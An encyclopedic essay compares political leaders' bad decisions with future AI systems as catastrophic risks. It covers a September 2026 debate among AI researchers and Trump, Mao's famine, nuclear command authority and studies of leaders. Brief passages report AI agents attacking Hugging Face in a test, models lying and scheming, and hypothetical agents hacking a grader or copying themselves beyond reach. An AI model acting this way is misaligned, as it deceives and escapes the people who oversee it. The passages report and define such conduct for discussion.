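# Political leaders' bad decisions and future AI systems compared as risks to humanity

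## The two dangers and what it means to compare them

Political leaders and artificial intelligence (AI) could each cause a disaster that threatens humanity as a whole. A president or prime minister can start a nuclear war, or fail to act while some other danger grows. AI companies are trying to build systems that surpass people at most intellectual work, and some of their own researchers fear that such systems would pursue aims nobody gave them and that nobody could stop them. Some people think the judgement of those who govern is the greater danger, while others think future AI systems are. In September 2026, AI researchers, the heads of their companies and the president of the United States took part in a public argument over the question.

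### The exchange of September 2026

On September 8 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, after three years of training models there and at its rival OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards superintelligence, a hypothetical AI more capable than the smartest humans, and were "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what their builders intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger added that his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade was more than 10 percent.

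This figure came from Hubinger, whose post appears word for word in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, but later accounts disagree about its source. John Feffer's *Is AI About to Destroy Humanity?* (2026) correctly credits Hubinger. The Philadelphia Inquirer editorial *America needs responsible leadership on AI development. It has Trump instead*, reprinted in The Korea Times, credits Coxon, and Truthout's *Trump Claims the Only AI "Guardrail" Needed Is Himself* likewise credits the researcher who had left. Coxon's statements, which International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI* reproduces at length, contain no percentage. He was describing his colleagues' beliefs when he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

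The retellings also leave out some of what Hubinger meant. In a follow-up post, he called the risk from current models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising once AI systems improve themselves. His figure therefore concerns future systems. An opinion writer at Common Dreams added the condition "if unregulated", which is not in the post.

Such a figure is a personal judgement from someone who works on the problem, so he knows a good deal about it, but he also works for a company with something to sell. International Business Times quotes his colleague Samuel Marks as saying that concern at Anthropic tends to rise with seniority. In the same article, the computer scientist Wendy Hall suggests that some of the messaging could be marketing, as Anthropic and OpenAI prepare to list on the stock market. Shin's *AI doomsday fears are real, but panic isn't the answer* cites a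 New York Times report that scientists outside the AI companies see the doomsday predictions very differently.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the work of preventing harm needed time to catch up. He also cited a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He proposed three steps short of a halt: every leading company should give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democracies should agree on safety standards and limits on their pace, and democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the plan and promised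 to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed it, though he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and companies could at most hold new capabilities back from the public.

President Donald Trump replied on September 14. The only control or guardrail that AI needs, he wrote, is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and the United States has one. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, reports the rest of the case he made: the government already holds criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and whoever wins AI wins, so a slowdown would please only China. Later that day Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a hoax, as RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) records. (Before the month was out the White House had a voluntary safety accord with the industry.)

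Trump's allies put the argument more mildly. In CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026), Vice President JD Vance granted that AI carries risks but distrusted companies that beg the government to regulate them, comparing their request to a Trojan horse. House Speaker Mike Johnson, quoted in Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, explained that by "hoax" the president meant the prediction that everyone will be dead in ten years, a kind of prediction the public has heard before. Vance has some reason for suspicion, since rules can protect large firms from small competitors. Johnson's argument is weaker than it looks. Every prediction of human extinction that anyone can look back on has failed, because nobody would be left to look back on a correct one. These failures are a good reason to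 distrust people who make such predictions carelessly, but they are weak evidence of whether a particular danger is real.

Trump's opponents objected to leaving so much to one person. Barack Obama asked for concrete laws, and Kamala Harris for a federal oversight body and an international agreement that includes China. EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail* describes the dispute as one between a president's judgement and arrangements that outlast any president, and fairly adds that Trump never denied the government a role. Both sides accept that if a strong and smart president is the guardrail, there is no guardrail under a weak or foolish one, so the danger from AI depends on how good the president is.

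Feffer's column appeared in English on September 30, with the subtitle "Or do we have more to worry about from Donald Trump?" He lists what AI models have done in recent tests, such as lying, scheming and trespassing, and remarks that this sounds like Trump. He thinks those who fear a hostile takeover by AI are describing what Trump has already done to American institutions. He then asks how likely people are to limit AI when they have failed to limit Trump. The column is polemical, and its analogy between two kinds of misconduct does not establish which is more dangerous. Feffer never says which is likelier to end in disaster, or which disaster would be larger. The gravest harm he puts a number on is tens of thousands of deaths from cuts in development aid. That is a terrible toll if he is right, but it is very different from the death of all humans that Hubinger had in mind.

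### Definitions

The participants used "danger", "catastrophe" and "control" for outcomes of very different sizes, so a comparison needs firmer terms.

A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a few years, which today means at least 800 million of about eight billion people. A nuclear war whose smoke ruined harvests and starved a billion people would qualify. The Second World War, which killed roughly 3 percent of the people then living, would fall short, as would the near-term scenario in Amodei's essay, in which a swarm of AI agents takes over the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

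An existential catastrophe is either extinction, meaning the death of every human being, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if few people died in its founding. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors recovered.

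A leader is the person who holds a state's highest executive power. The US president and the British prime minister are leaders, but King Charles III, who reigns without governing, is not. AI company executives such as Amodei and Altman are not leaders in this sense, though executives make many of the decisions that shape AI. Sadler, in *Will AI destroy the human race by the end of the decade?*, quotes Florida's governor Ron DeSantis, who wrote that the country's founders feared government power and would today fear the concentration of technological power in a few companies. A reckless decision by an executive, though a human failing, does not count as a leader's bad decision.

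Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. Suppose a company tells an agent to pass a test of its programming skill, and the agent breaks into the computer that marks the test. Truthout quotes Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, on the underlying difficulty, which is that nobody knows how to reliably instil a designer's priorities in a new model. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they run. If the cheating agent's operators notice and switch it off, they have kept control of a misaligned system, but they have lost control if it has already copied itself to computers they cannot reach.

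People can deliberately use an obedient AI to do harm, and such harm does not involve misalignment. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* lists three disasters that Amodei considers plausible: AI seizes power, autocratic states use it for repression, and individuals use it to make biological weapons. The first would be misalignment, because the AI would be acting against its makers' intentions. In the second, the AI would do exactly what the ruler wants, so that case belongs at least as much to the danger from leaders as to the danger from AI.

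Two further terms, effective altruism and longtermism, concern how people rank such dangers. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money or effort. An effective altruist with a thousand dollars to give might ask whether spending it on mosquito nets or on research into preventing nuclear war would save more lives. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. A longtermist might pay for a shelter that could save only a few thousand people, because their descendants could rebuild civilisation and live in it for many thousands of years. People can support either one without the other.

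### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says that leaders are a greater danger than AI may be making any of four claims.

1. Likelihood: leaders are likelier than AI systems to cause a global catastrophe soon.
2. Severity: the catastrophe that a leader causes would be worse than the one that AI systems cause.
3. Causation: leaders' decisions are themselves a cause of the danger from AI.
4. Effort: a given amount of money or work does more good when spent on leadership than when spent on AI.

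The likelihood claim is appealing because leaders already have the means. Common Dreams' *Apologies to Caligula* comes close to making this claim when it suggests that the real issue may be how easy people had made it to kill off the human race before AI came along. Nuclear weapons and people with the authority to use them exist today, whereas the superintelligence that worries Hubinger does not yet exist. The argument depends heavily on the word "soon". It is strong over one year but much weaker over thirty, because developers may have built superintelligence by then.

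The severity claim needs different support, because severity depends on how many people survive, whether they can recover, and what kind of life they can have afterwards. The Common Dreams opinion writer who quotes Hubinger thinks that war, nuclear weapons and global warming remain within human control, while AI may soon escape it. That would count against the claim, since people who keep control can stop a disaster partway. Yet he also writes that a global nuclear war would end life on the planet, and if that is true, AI could do no worse.

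A person can consistently accept the likelihood claim and reject the severity claim, believing that leaders are more likely to cause a catastrophe but that one caused by AI would be worse. For example, a voter might believe that a leader's decision to launch nuclear weapons is the most likely way for a tenth of humanity to die in the next ten years. She might also believe that many people would survive such a war and eventually rebuild, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would leave no survivors.

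Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which danger is greater. Suppose, with figures invented for the arithmetic, that a war that would kill half of humanity is twice as likely as an AI disaster that would kill everyone. If p is the chance of the AI disaster, its expected toll is p × 8 billion deaths. The expected toll of the war is 2p × 4 billion, which is the same number. The two dangers are therefore equal for someone who counts only people alive now. For a longtermist, the AI disaster is far worse, because extinction also prevents every later generation from existing.

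The causation claim is the easiest one to see in the September exchange. The Inquirer calls Trump the biggest obstacle to responsible leadership on AI, and Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) treats the president's enthusiasm for a race as a source of the danger. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) makes the claim more generally, without blaming any politician. It argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, so nobody should treat them as fixed odds.

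If that is right, the two dangers overlap, and simple comparison breaks down. Consider the next global catastrophe within some period. Let A stand for its coming about through AI systems that people cannot control, and L for its coming about through a leader's bad decision. The chance that at least one of these happens is

P(A or L) = P(A) + P(L) − P(A and L).

The last term covers cases with both causes, such as a president who scraps a safety rule and a company that then releases a system the rule would have stopped. Adding the two probabilities without subtracting this term counts those cases twice. In the extreme case, where no AI catastrophe can happen unless some leader has blundered, every instance of A is also an instance of L, so P(L) cannot be smaller than P(A), however dangerous AI becomes. Leaders would then rank as the greater danger merely because of how the cases were classified.

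It is more useful to ask how much the chance of catastrophe would fall if leaders decided well but the technology stayed as it is, and how much it would fall if the technology were safe but leaders stayed as they are. The disagreement about Trump is about the first case. His defenders believe that a more cautious American president would only let China take the lead, which would not make the world safer. Harris believes that such a president could reach an agreement that also binds China. Someone who blames the AI danger on a leader needs to show that a different decision was available and would have reduced the danger.

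The effort claim does not follow from the other three. A donor may believe that bad leadership is more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, would cause a worse one, and adds to the danger from AI, and may still give to AI safety research. Presidential elections already attract enormous sums and the attention of millions, so one more donation may change nothing, while a small research group may need that donation to hire its next member. Conversely, someone who fears AI far more than any president may decide that the most effective way to reduce the danger from AI is to help elect a careful president.

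## What makes a leader's decision bad, and how much individual leaders matter

The claim that leaders endanger humanity depends on the assumptions that they make some bad decisions that a better leader would have avoided, and that it makes a real difference who holds office.

### Decision quality

Decision quality means how well a leader made a decision given what anyone could have known at the time, regardless of the outcome. A leader who decides well does four things: looks for relevant information even when it is unwelcome, weighs real alternatives, lets advisers disagree without losing their jobs, and is no more confident than the evidence allows.

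Outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of a decision because luck affects them. If a gamble has a one in ten chance of ending in disaster, nine out of ten leaders who take it will look shrewd. A leader who takes ten independent gambles of this kind has only a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of avoiding disaster, but may look brilliant for years even if disaster eventually comes.

A fairly sound decision process can still lead to a bad outcome, as it did for US president Gerald Ford in 1976. A soldier in New Jersey had died of a swine flu that scientists thought resembled the deadly strain of 1918. Ford called in leading virologists, asked whether anyone objected to vaccinating the whole country, and offered to hear doubters in private. None came forward. More than 40 million Americans took the vaccine, the epidemic never arrived, and the government stopped the programme after several hundred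 people developed a paralysing nerve disorder. Critics reasonably object that Ford could have stored the vaccine until the disease spread, an option his advisers barely considered. His defenders reply that waiting would have led to deaths if the virus had spread quickly.

A risky decision can also turn out well for the leader who makes it. In March 1936, Adolf Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a border region that Germany had promised by treaty to keep free of soldiers. The French army was stronger, and his generals were nervous, but France did nothing. The decision served Hitler's aims very well, and he learned from it that he could ignore cautious advice. He may simply have understood the French government better than his generals did. It is often hard to tell from outside whether a leader was perceptive or lucky.

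The Rhineland case also shows that how well a leader makes decisions is a separate question from what the leader is trying to achieve. A ruler could plan a massacre with good information, several options and frank advisers. Leaders can therefore be dangerous because they make decisions poorly or because their aims are harmful.

### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong, who had ruled China since 1949, set out to turn a poor farming country into an industrial power within a few years. Officials merged village cooperatives into some 26,000 communes, which took over the land and even the cooking. Tens of millions of peasants left the fields to smelt steel in small furnaces, and much of the metal was useless.

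In 1958 local officials competed to report record harvests, because enthusiasm won promotion and because a campaign against "rightists" the year before had punished about half a million people, many for criticism that the party had invited. The government announced a harvest of 375 million tonnes of grain, nearly double the previous year's, but the true figure was about 200 million. The state then took its share based on the reported harvests, which left many villages without enough to eat, and it kept exporting grain. By 1960 the harvest had fallen to about 144 million tonnes. Estimates of deaths from the famine range from about 15 million to 45 million, with many near 30 million.

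Mao's decisions on the Great Leap Forward fail on all four parts of decision quality. Colleagues who favoured slower growth had to criticise themselves in early 1958, so he lost the main alternative before the programme began. He applied untested methods across the country, such as planting seedlings so densely that they choked one another. He came to doubt the harvest reports, and in early 1959 he lowered some targets. But when his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, described the programme's failures in a private letter that July, Mao circulated the letter, dismissed Peng and began a campaign against officials who shared Peng's views. Deaths peaked the following year. Launching the programme was reckless, but persisting in 1959 was the worse decision, because by then Mao had heard what was going wrong.

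The weather was poor in places, as Mao's defenders point out, but in 1962 China's head of state, Liu Shaoqi, repeated peasants' verdict that the disaster was three parts natural and seven parts man-made. Mao's defenders also cite the Soviet Union's withdrawal of its engineers in 1960, but the engineers worked mainly in industry and left after the famine had begun. Subordinates did lie to Mao, as his defenders say, but he punished people for telling the truth.

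Mao caused probably the deadliest famine in history, which killed thirty million people, about 1 percent of the three billion then alive. A global catastrophe would have required 300 million deaths. The famine fell far short of that even though Mao ruled more than a fifth of humanity with few restraints. A leader would need something more destructive than farm policy to reach that threshold.

### A decision that lowered the danger

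In December 1987 the US president, Ronald Reagan, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Some of these missiles could have reached their targets within minutes, leaving the other side almost no time to check whether an alarm was false. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, and each had let the other's inspectors watch.

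Negotiators had worked for years on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty before Reagan and Gorbachev signed it in December 1987. Earlier that year Gorbachev had dropped his demand that Reagan first accept limits on missile defence, which showed that he could revise a position that was not working. Inspectors could check Soviet compliance, so Reagan did not have to rely on goodwill. The former president Richard Nixon and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, made a serious public case against the treaty, warning that it would leave Western Europe exposed to larger Soviet armies. The Senate debated their objections and approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. The treaty covered only a small share of the two arsenals, and it ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

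Reagan and Gorbachev had been less careful at Reykjavik in October 1986, when they came close, over one weekend, to agreeing to abolish all nuclear weapons, a step the American military chiefs had not studied. Admirers think this boldness made the later treaty possible, while critics think it was reckless. The quality of a leader's decisions can vary greatly within a year, so it is better to judge each decision separately.

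### Causes of bad decisions

Poor judgement is a failure to seek or use available information, and even a healthy, well-meaning leader can show it. Malevolent traits (strong narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism or sadism) affect what a leader wants, but may not reduce the leader's ability to get it. Illness and age reduce abilities the leader once had. After a severe stroke in October 1919, US president Woodrow Wilson refused the compromises that might have brought his country into the League of Nations, while his wife and doctor concealed how ill he was. Historians disagree about how much the stroke contributed to his refusal, since he had been stubborn before it.

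Ideology can make a leader treat evidence against a policy as disloyal or irrelevant. Jones and Olken (2005) mention in *Do Leaders Matter?* that Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's ruler, described the war with Iraq in strictly religious terms, which is said to have prevented peace talks for years. Institutions can also cause leaders of ordinary ability to make bad decisions, by giving them false reports or by giving nobody the power to object. If a competent and decent person in the same post would probably have made the same mistake, the institutions are the main cause.

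The Great Leap Forward had several of these causes at once, and Mao had weakened the institutions that might have corrected him. It matters which causes are present because they have different remedies. For example, rules for replacing a sick president don't help when the president is healthy but a fanatic, and better briefings don't help when a leader intends the harm.

### Althaus and Baumann on malevolent leaders

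Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that the character of those in power deserves far more attention from people who care about the long-term future. By malevolent people they mean those at the extreme end of the four traits, such as someone who kills former friends to consolidate power. Psychologists find that these traits tend to occur together and to change little over a lifetime. The argument has four premises:

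1. People with strong malevolent traits often reach power.
2. In power, they do much more harm than others would in their place.
3. Some of this harm lasts, or makes lasting catastrophes more likely.
4. Feasible measures could reduce their influence.

Althaus and Baumann support the claim that malevolent people often reach power by listing dictators such as Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot. They add that narcissists and Machiavellians want power more than most people do, and that these traits may help them win it. The list shows that such people can reach the top, but not how common they are among leaders. Finding that out would require assessing ordinary leaders in the same way.

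The claim about harm is harder to establish. Hitler, Stalin and Mao presided over some of history's worst atrocities, but instability and extremist ideology may explain those better than personality does. Althaus and Baumann also concede that historians may look for cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in the rest. They respond by pointing to rulers who came to power in autocratic systems and governed comparatively well, among them Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Juan Carlos I of Spain. These examples are a good answer to the view that the system alone determines how rulers behave, but they don't show how much of the difference came from character and how much from the time and place.

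They expect malevolent leaders to do lasting damage by spreading extremism, making war between great powers more likely, corrupting public institutions and acting recklessly in emergencies like the Cuban missile crisis. They also fear that such a ruler could use advanced technology to make his rule permanent. Their evidence includes a study which found that US presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. They call the evidence for these links fairly weak and say they are only somewhat confident.

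They propose research into tests for malevolent traits that are hard to cheat, since most existing tests are interviews or questionnaires, which a clever liar can defeat. The new tests might use reports from former colleagues, background checks and perhaps one day brain imaging. Parties and governments could then screen candidates much as agencies already vet people for top-secret clearance. The proposals also include promoting democracy, reducing instability and polarisation, and electing more women, since strong malevolent traits are more common among men. The most controversial proposal concerns choosing among embryos by their genes, if that becomes possible. They do not advocate genetic enhancement, but if it happens they want parents to be able to avoid embryos with an extreme genetic tendency towards these traits.

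The difficulty of measuring malevolence is a serious obstacle to screening leaders for it. Researchers have mostly studied psychopaths in prison, and Althaus and Baumann point out that the most dangerous people are probably the self-controlled ones who never get caught. Even a good test would wrongly flag many people if high malevolence is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 candidate in 100 is highly malevolent, and that a test detects 90 percent of these but also wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. Among 10,000 candidates, it would flag 90 highly malevolent people and 495 others, so about five out of six people flagged would be false positives.

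Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that such measures could also be abused. A government could brand its opponents psychopaths, and a regime that selected against "antisocial" tendencies could be breeding people for obedience. Screening is also least likely to work in the countries that need it most, because it requires an independent body that can reject candidates, and the countries that have one already restrain their leaders most. Nor would it stop someone who takes power in a coup. The political remedies therefore look stronger, though Althaus and Baumann accept that many people already work on them.

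### Evidence from leaders' deaths

A country's troubles can cause a change of leader, since voters remove presidents in recessions and officers plot coups in crises. A simple comparison of countries before and after a change of leader therefore cannot show whether individual leaders matter. Jones and Olken avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths does not depend on the country's troubles.

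They collected data on leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and found 57 usable deaths. For each, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the year of death with growth in the five years after it. Growth fluctuates anyway, so they divided the square of each change by the value that ordinary fluctuation would predict, and averaged the results. This average, J, should be about 1 if leaders make no difference. It was 1.31. The size of a leader's effect, θ, then follows from

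θ² = (J − 1) × σ² / T,

where σ is the usual year-to-year variation in growth (0.060, or 6 percentage points) and T is the five years of each period. The formula assumes that a leader's quality is unrelated to the predecessor's. It gives a θ of about 0.015, which means that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. Over a decade that would make an economy 16 percent larger.

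In one of their tests, the probability of getting so large a result by chance was about 6 in 100, and in another it was about 2 in 100. When they shifted the comparison to five or six years before the deaths, the effect disappeared, as it should have. Growth was as likely to fall after a death as to rise, since some countries lost a good leader and others a bad one.

The effect came from autocracies. Among 29 autocrats J was 1.62, which implies 2.1 percentage points of growth a year, while among 22 democratic leaders it was 1.00. The effect was strongest among the nine autocrats who ruled without political parties. China fits the pattern, since it grew 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent a year after his death, but other things changed too, so one country's history isn't enough to isolate his influence.

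Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated how much individual leaders contributed to economic growth and found that few of the estimates were statistically significant. Leaders can still matter in general, but it is difficult to know which ones are good for growth, so people should be cautious about blaming or crediting a particular president for a country's fortunes.

### Evidence from assassinations

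*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2009) similarly relies on chance, in this case whether assassination attempts succeed. If chance decides the outcome of an attack, countries whose leaders survived show what would have happened in the other countries had their leaders survived too. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off that would probably have killed him. He left when he did because bad weather had ruled out flying and he had to catch a train.

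In their working paper, Jones and Olken (2007) counted 298 assassination attempts on national leaders since 1875. In 251 of them the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb, and 59 leaders died. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt, and there were signs of the difference ten years later. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect. Part of the difference may come from the failed attempts, since an autocrat who survives may crack down. Jones and Olken think the killings account for most of it, but they call that part of their analysis more speculative.

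The results on war were weaker. A leader's death seemed to intensify small conflicts and shorten large ones, though the evidence on large wars was marginal. It had no detectable effect on whether a new war began. Their 2005 study of natural deaths also found no unusual change in conflict. Both studies could have missed a real effect, because wars are rare and a dead leader's successor is often a close colleague with similar policies.

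### Evidence from leaders' backgrounds

Horowitz and Stam (2014), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, looked for causes of war in the earlier lives of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. Scholars had long disagreed about whether military service makes people readier to use force or more cautious. Those who thought it made people cautious cited the German generals who at times discouraged Hitler's military adventures. Horowitz and Stam suspected that the answer depended on whether a leader had seen combat, because service without combat makes a person comfortable with armed force but does not teach its horrors.

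In a 2012 manuscript of the study, Horowitz and Stam estimated the yearly chance that a leader starts a militarised dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Their model accounted for the country's power, its type of government and the leader's age.

| Leader's background | Chance of starting a dispute in a year |
|---|---|
| No military service | 12% |
| Combat experience | 13% |
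| Former rebel | 17% |
| Military service without combat | 18% |
| Former rebel, and military service without combat | 24% |

Leaders who had served without seeing combat were also more likely to start full wars. Combat veterans were more aggressive than others only in strict autocracies and military regimes. One proposed explanation is that men who respond to combat with aggression are more likely to rise to power under those regimes.

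These leaders' early lives were not assigned at random, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from deaths. A country that expects war might choose a former soldier as leader, and war might then come for reasons unrelated to him. Horowitz and Stam reply that such a country would prefer a combat veteran, so combat veterans should show the strongest link with disputes, but they do not. They also controlled for whether another state had challenged the country in the previous five years. Their reply is reasonable, though unmeasured differences between countries may remain.

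Horowitz and Stam, with Cali Ellis, extended the research to other parts of leaders' lives in the book *Why Leaders Fight* (2015). In *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?* (2016), Ellis, Stam and Horowitz concluded that voters can learn something important about the risk of war from candidates' backgrounds. This is true only on average, since most leaders who served in the military without seeing combat start no dispute in a given year.

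### Do circumstances decide?

An old objection is that leaders do what their situation requires. Leo Tolstoy thought the great figures of history were labels that people attach afterwards to events no one controls. Karl Marx thought leaders had some choice, but only among options inherited from the past. Many scholars of international relations have explained war by the balance of power and the institutions of states. On this view, a different Soviet leader would also have signed the 1987 missile treaty, because the Soviet economy could not sustain the arms race.

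*He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, a War on the Rocks review of *Why Leaders Fight*, says the book should have been unnecessary because everyone knows that Hitler made a difference. Such examples persuade people but don't settle how much individual leaders matter. A feature from the University of Virginia's Batten School describes how Winston Churchill outmanoeuvred his foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, in May 1940 and committed Britain to fight on. It also cites Kaiser Wilhelm II's decision to mobilise in 1914 as a case where one man mattered. A determinist can answer that Wilhelm's alliances and his army's timetables had left him little choice.

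The studies of leaders' deaths are better evidence against the view that circumstances alone decide a country's path, because in autocracies that path often changes when a blood clot or a bullet happens to kill the leader. Jones and Olken conclude that the sociologist Max Weber came closest to the truth: individuals matter where institutions are too weak to restrain them. Circumstances still limit what leaders can do, and Horowitz and Stam note that even Mao and Stalin had to work within a party central committee.

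### Rare and very large catastrophes

These studies measure leaders' influence on economic growth, forms of government and disputes, many of which killed few people or none. No event in the period they cover killed a tenth of humanity, so their findings may be a poor guide to how much a leader would matter in a catastrophe of that size.

More data of the same kind would help only slowly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a cautious leader has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a nuclear war, and a reckless leader has a 2 in 1,000 chance. After 300 years of rule by each kind, there would still be about a 40 percent chance that neither had started one, in which case their records would not show that one kind was twice as dangerous.

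The finding that democratic leaders barely affect growth does not apply to nuclear war either. A president who wants to change the economy needs a legislature, a central bank and millions of businesses to respond, but the president of the United States can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

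## How one leader's order could start a nuclear war

Nuclear war is the clearest route from one person's judgement to a global catastrophe. The best-documented case is the American president's power to act alone, which specialists call sole authority. The argument that such power endangers humanity has four premises:

1. One person can give the order.
2. The people who receive the order would obey it.
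3. The pressure of a crisis makes a leader's judgement worse.
4. A first use of nuclear weapons could escalate until it killed a tenth of humanity.

### Who can give the order

A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase called the "football", which holds communications equipment and a set of prepared strike options. The president would probably first hold a short telephone conference with the defence secretary and senior generals, though no law requires one. He would then choose an option and read out a code that proves his identity to officers in the Pentagon's command centre. They would send an encrypted message to the launch crews, who would check it against codes in their safes and turn their keys together. Missiles in silos could launch about five minutes after the president's decision, and missiles on submarines about ten minutes after that, and nobody could call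 them back.

*The Overlooked Threat of Nuclear War* (Quist, 2020) quotes William Perry, a former US defence secretary, and Tom Collina, who point out that neither the defence secretary nor Congress has a role in the president's decision to launch nuclear weapons. Quist recounts that Donald Trump kept the authority to order a launch in October 2020 while he was being treated for COVID-19 with dexamethasone, a steroid that can cause confusion and mania. Whether or not the drug affected him, nobody had to certify that he was fit to give the order.

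In 1945, President Harry Truman reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself, partly to keep it away from generals who might treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. Later presidents kept sole authority because Soviet missiles could arrive within half an hour, too soon for a committee to debate. Defenders of sole authority object that the legal power alone doesn't show how a president would use it. A president who demanded a strike for no apparent reason would probably face a conference of alarmed advisers, but they could only try to change his mind.

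Other nuclear states have different arrangements, and some keep the details secret.

| State | Who can order a strike | Role of other people | First use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president alone | Officers check that the order is genuine and pass it on | Keeps the option |
| Russia | The president, according to published doctrine | The defence minister and the chief of the general staff also have nuclear briefcases, but outsiders do not know whether either could block an order | Keeps the option |
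| China | The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs | Outsiders do not know whether the chairman could act alone | Promises never to strike first |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister | Submarine officers carry out the order | Keeps the option |

Collective control by China's Central Military Commission may restrain Xi less than it appears to, since he has removed several of its other members since 2023. Each British prime minister writes a letter for submarine commanders to open if an attack has destroyed the government, so they could receive a launch order from a prime minister who has already died. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, warns in TRT World's *Nuclear brink* that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, has the same virtually unrestrained power as Trump.

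### Whether officers would obey

American officers have a duty to refuse illegal orders. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the country's nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that this duty covers nuclear orders too. When a senator asked what would happen after a refusal, Kehler said he did not know exactly.

The duty to refuse illegal orders is a weak safeguard. Military lawyers review the prepared options in advance, so an order to carry one out looks legal. Launch crews don't know the reasons for an order or, in most cases, its targets. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the air force discharged him. The law on targets is also less clear than such a duty requires. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) observed during the Iran war that Washington has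 long been ambiguous about what it considers legal in war.

Senior officials have sometimes tried to add a check. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary in 1974, later said that he had told commanders to consult him before acting on unusual orders from Richard Nixon, who was close to resigning and reportedly drinking heavily. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, America's most senior officer, reminded the Pentagon's command centre that he had to take part in any launch procedure. These episodes suggest that a strange order might meet resistance. But relying on resistance is a problem, because a general who can block an elected president's lawful order has taken a power that nobody gave him.

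### The Cuban missile crisis

In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to station nuclear missiles secretly in Cuba. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion and to offset a large American lead in long-range missiles. His colleague Anastas Mikoyan warned him that the Americans would find the missiles and react dangerously, but Khrushchev went ahead.

President John F. Kennedy learned of the missiles on October 16. He kept the discovery secret for most of a week while a group of advisers argued over what to do. The military chiefs urged him to bomb the missile sites and then invade. Kennedy leaned towards an air strike on the first day, but the air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and he settled on a naval blockade. This left Khrushchev time to reconsider. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, told Kennedy that a blockade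 was almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

Khrushchev turned back most of the ships carrying weapons. On October 26 he offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, and the next day he also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Most of Kennedy's advisers opposed that trade because it would look like a betrayal of an ally. Kennedy agreed to it anyway, on condition that it stayed secret. Castro urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear attack on the United States if it invaded Cuba. Khrushchev refused, and on October 28 he announced that he would withdraw the missiles.

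The crisis is good evidence against the third premise, that pressure makes judgement worse. Both leaders grew more careful as the danger grew, and both were more careful than some of their advisers. Kennedy considered real alternatives and let his advisers disagree with him. But he and Khrushchev had also created the danger. Khrushchev had gambled that he could hide the missiles, and Kennedy had backed a failed invasion of Cuba by exiles the year before and was still sponsoring sabotage there. Khrushchev's defenders can answer that his gamble won an American promise not to invade Cuba and the removal of American missiles from Turkey.

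Kennedy was also lucky. American intelligence greatly underestimated the Soviet force in Cuba, which numbered more than 40,000 troops, and Washington did not know that the force had roughly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons. Kennedy was right to reject his chiefs' advice to invade, but he did not know the best reason to reject it, which was that American troops might have met nuclear weapons on the beaches.

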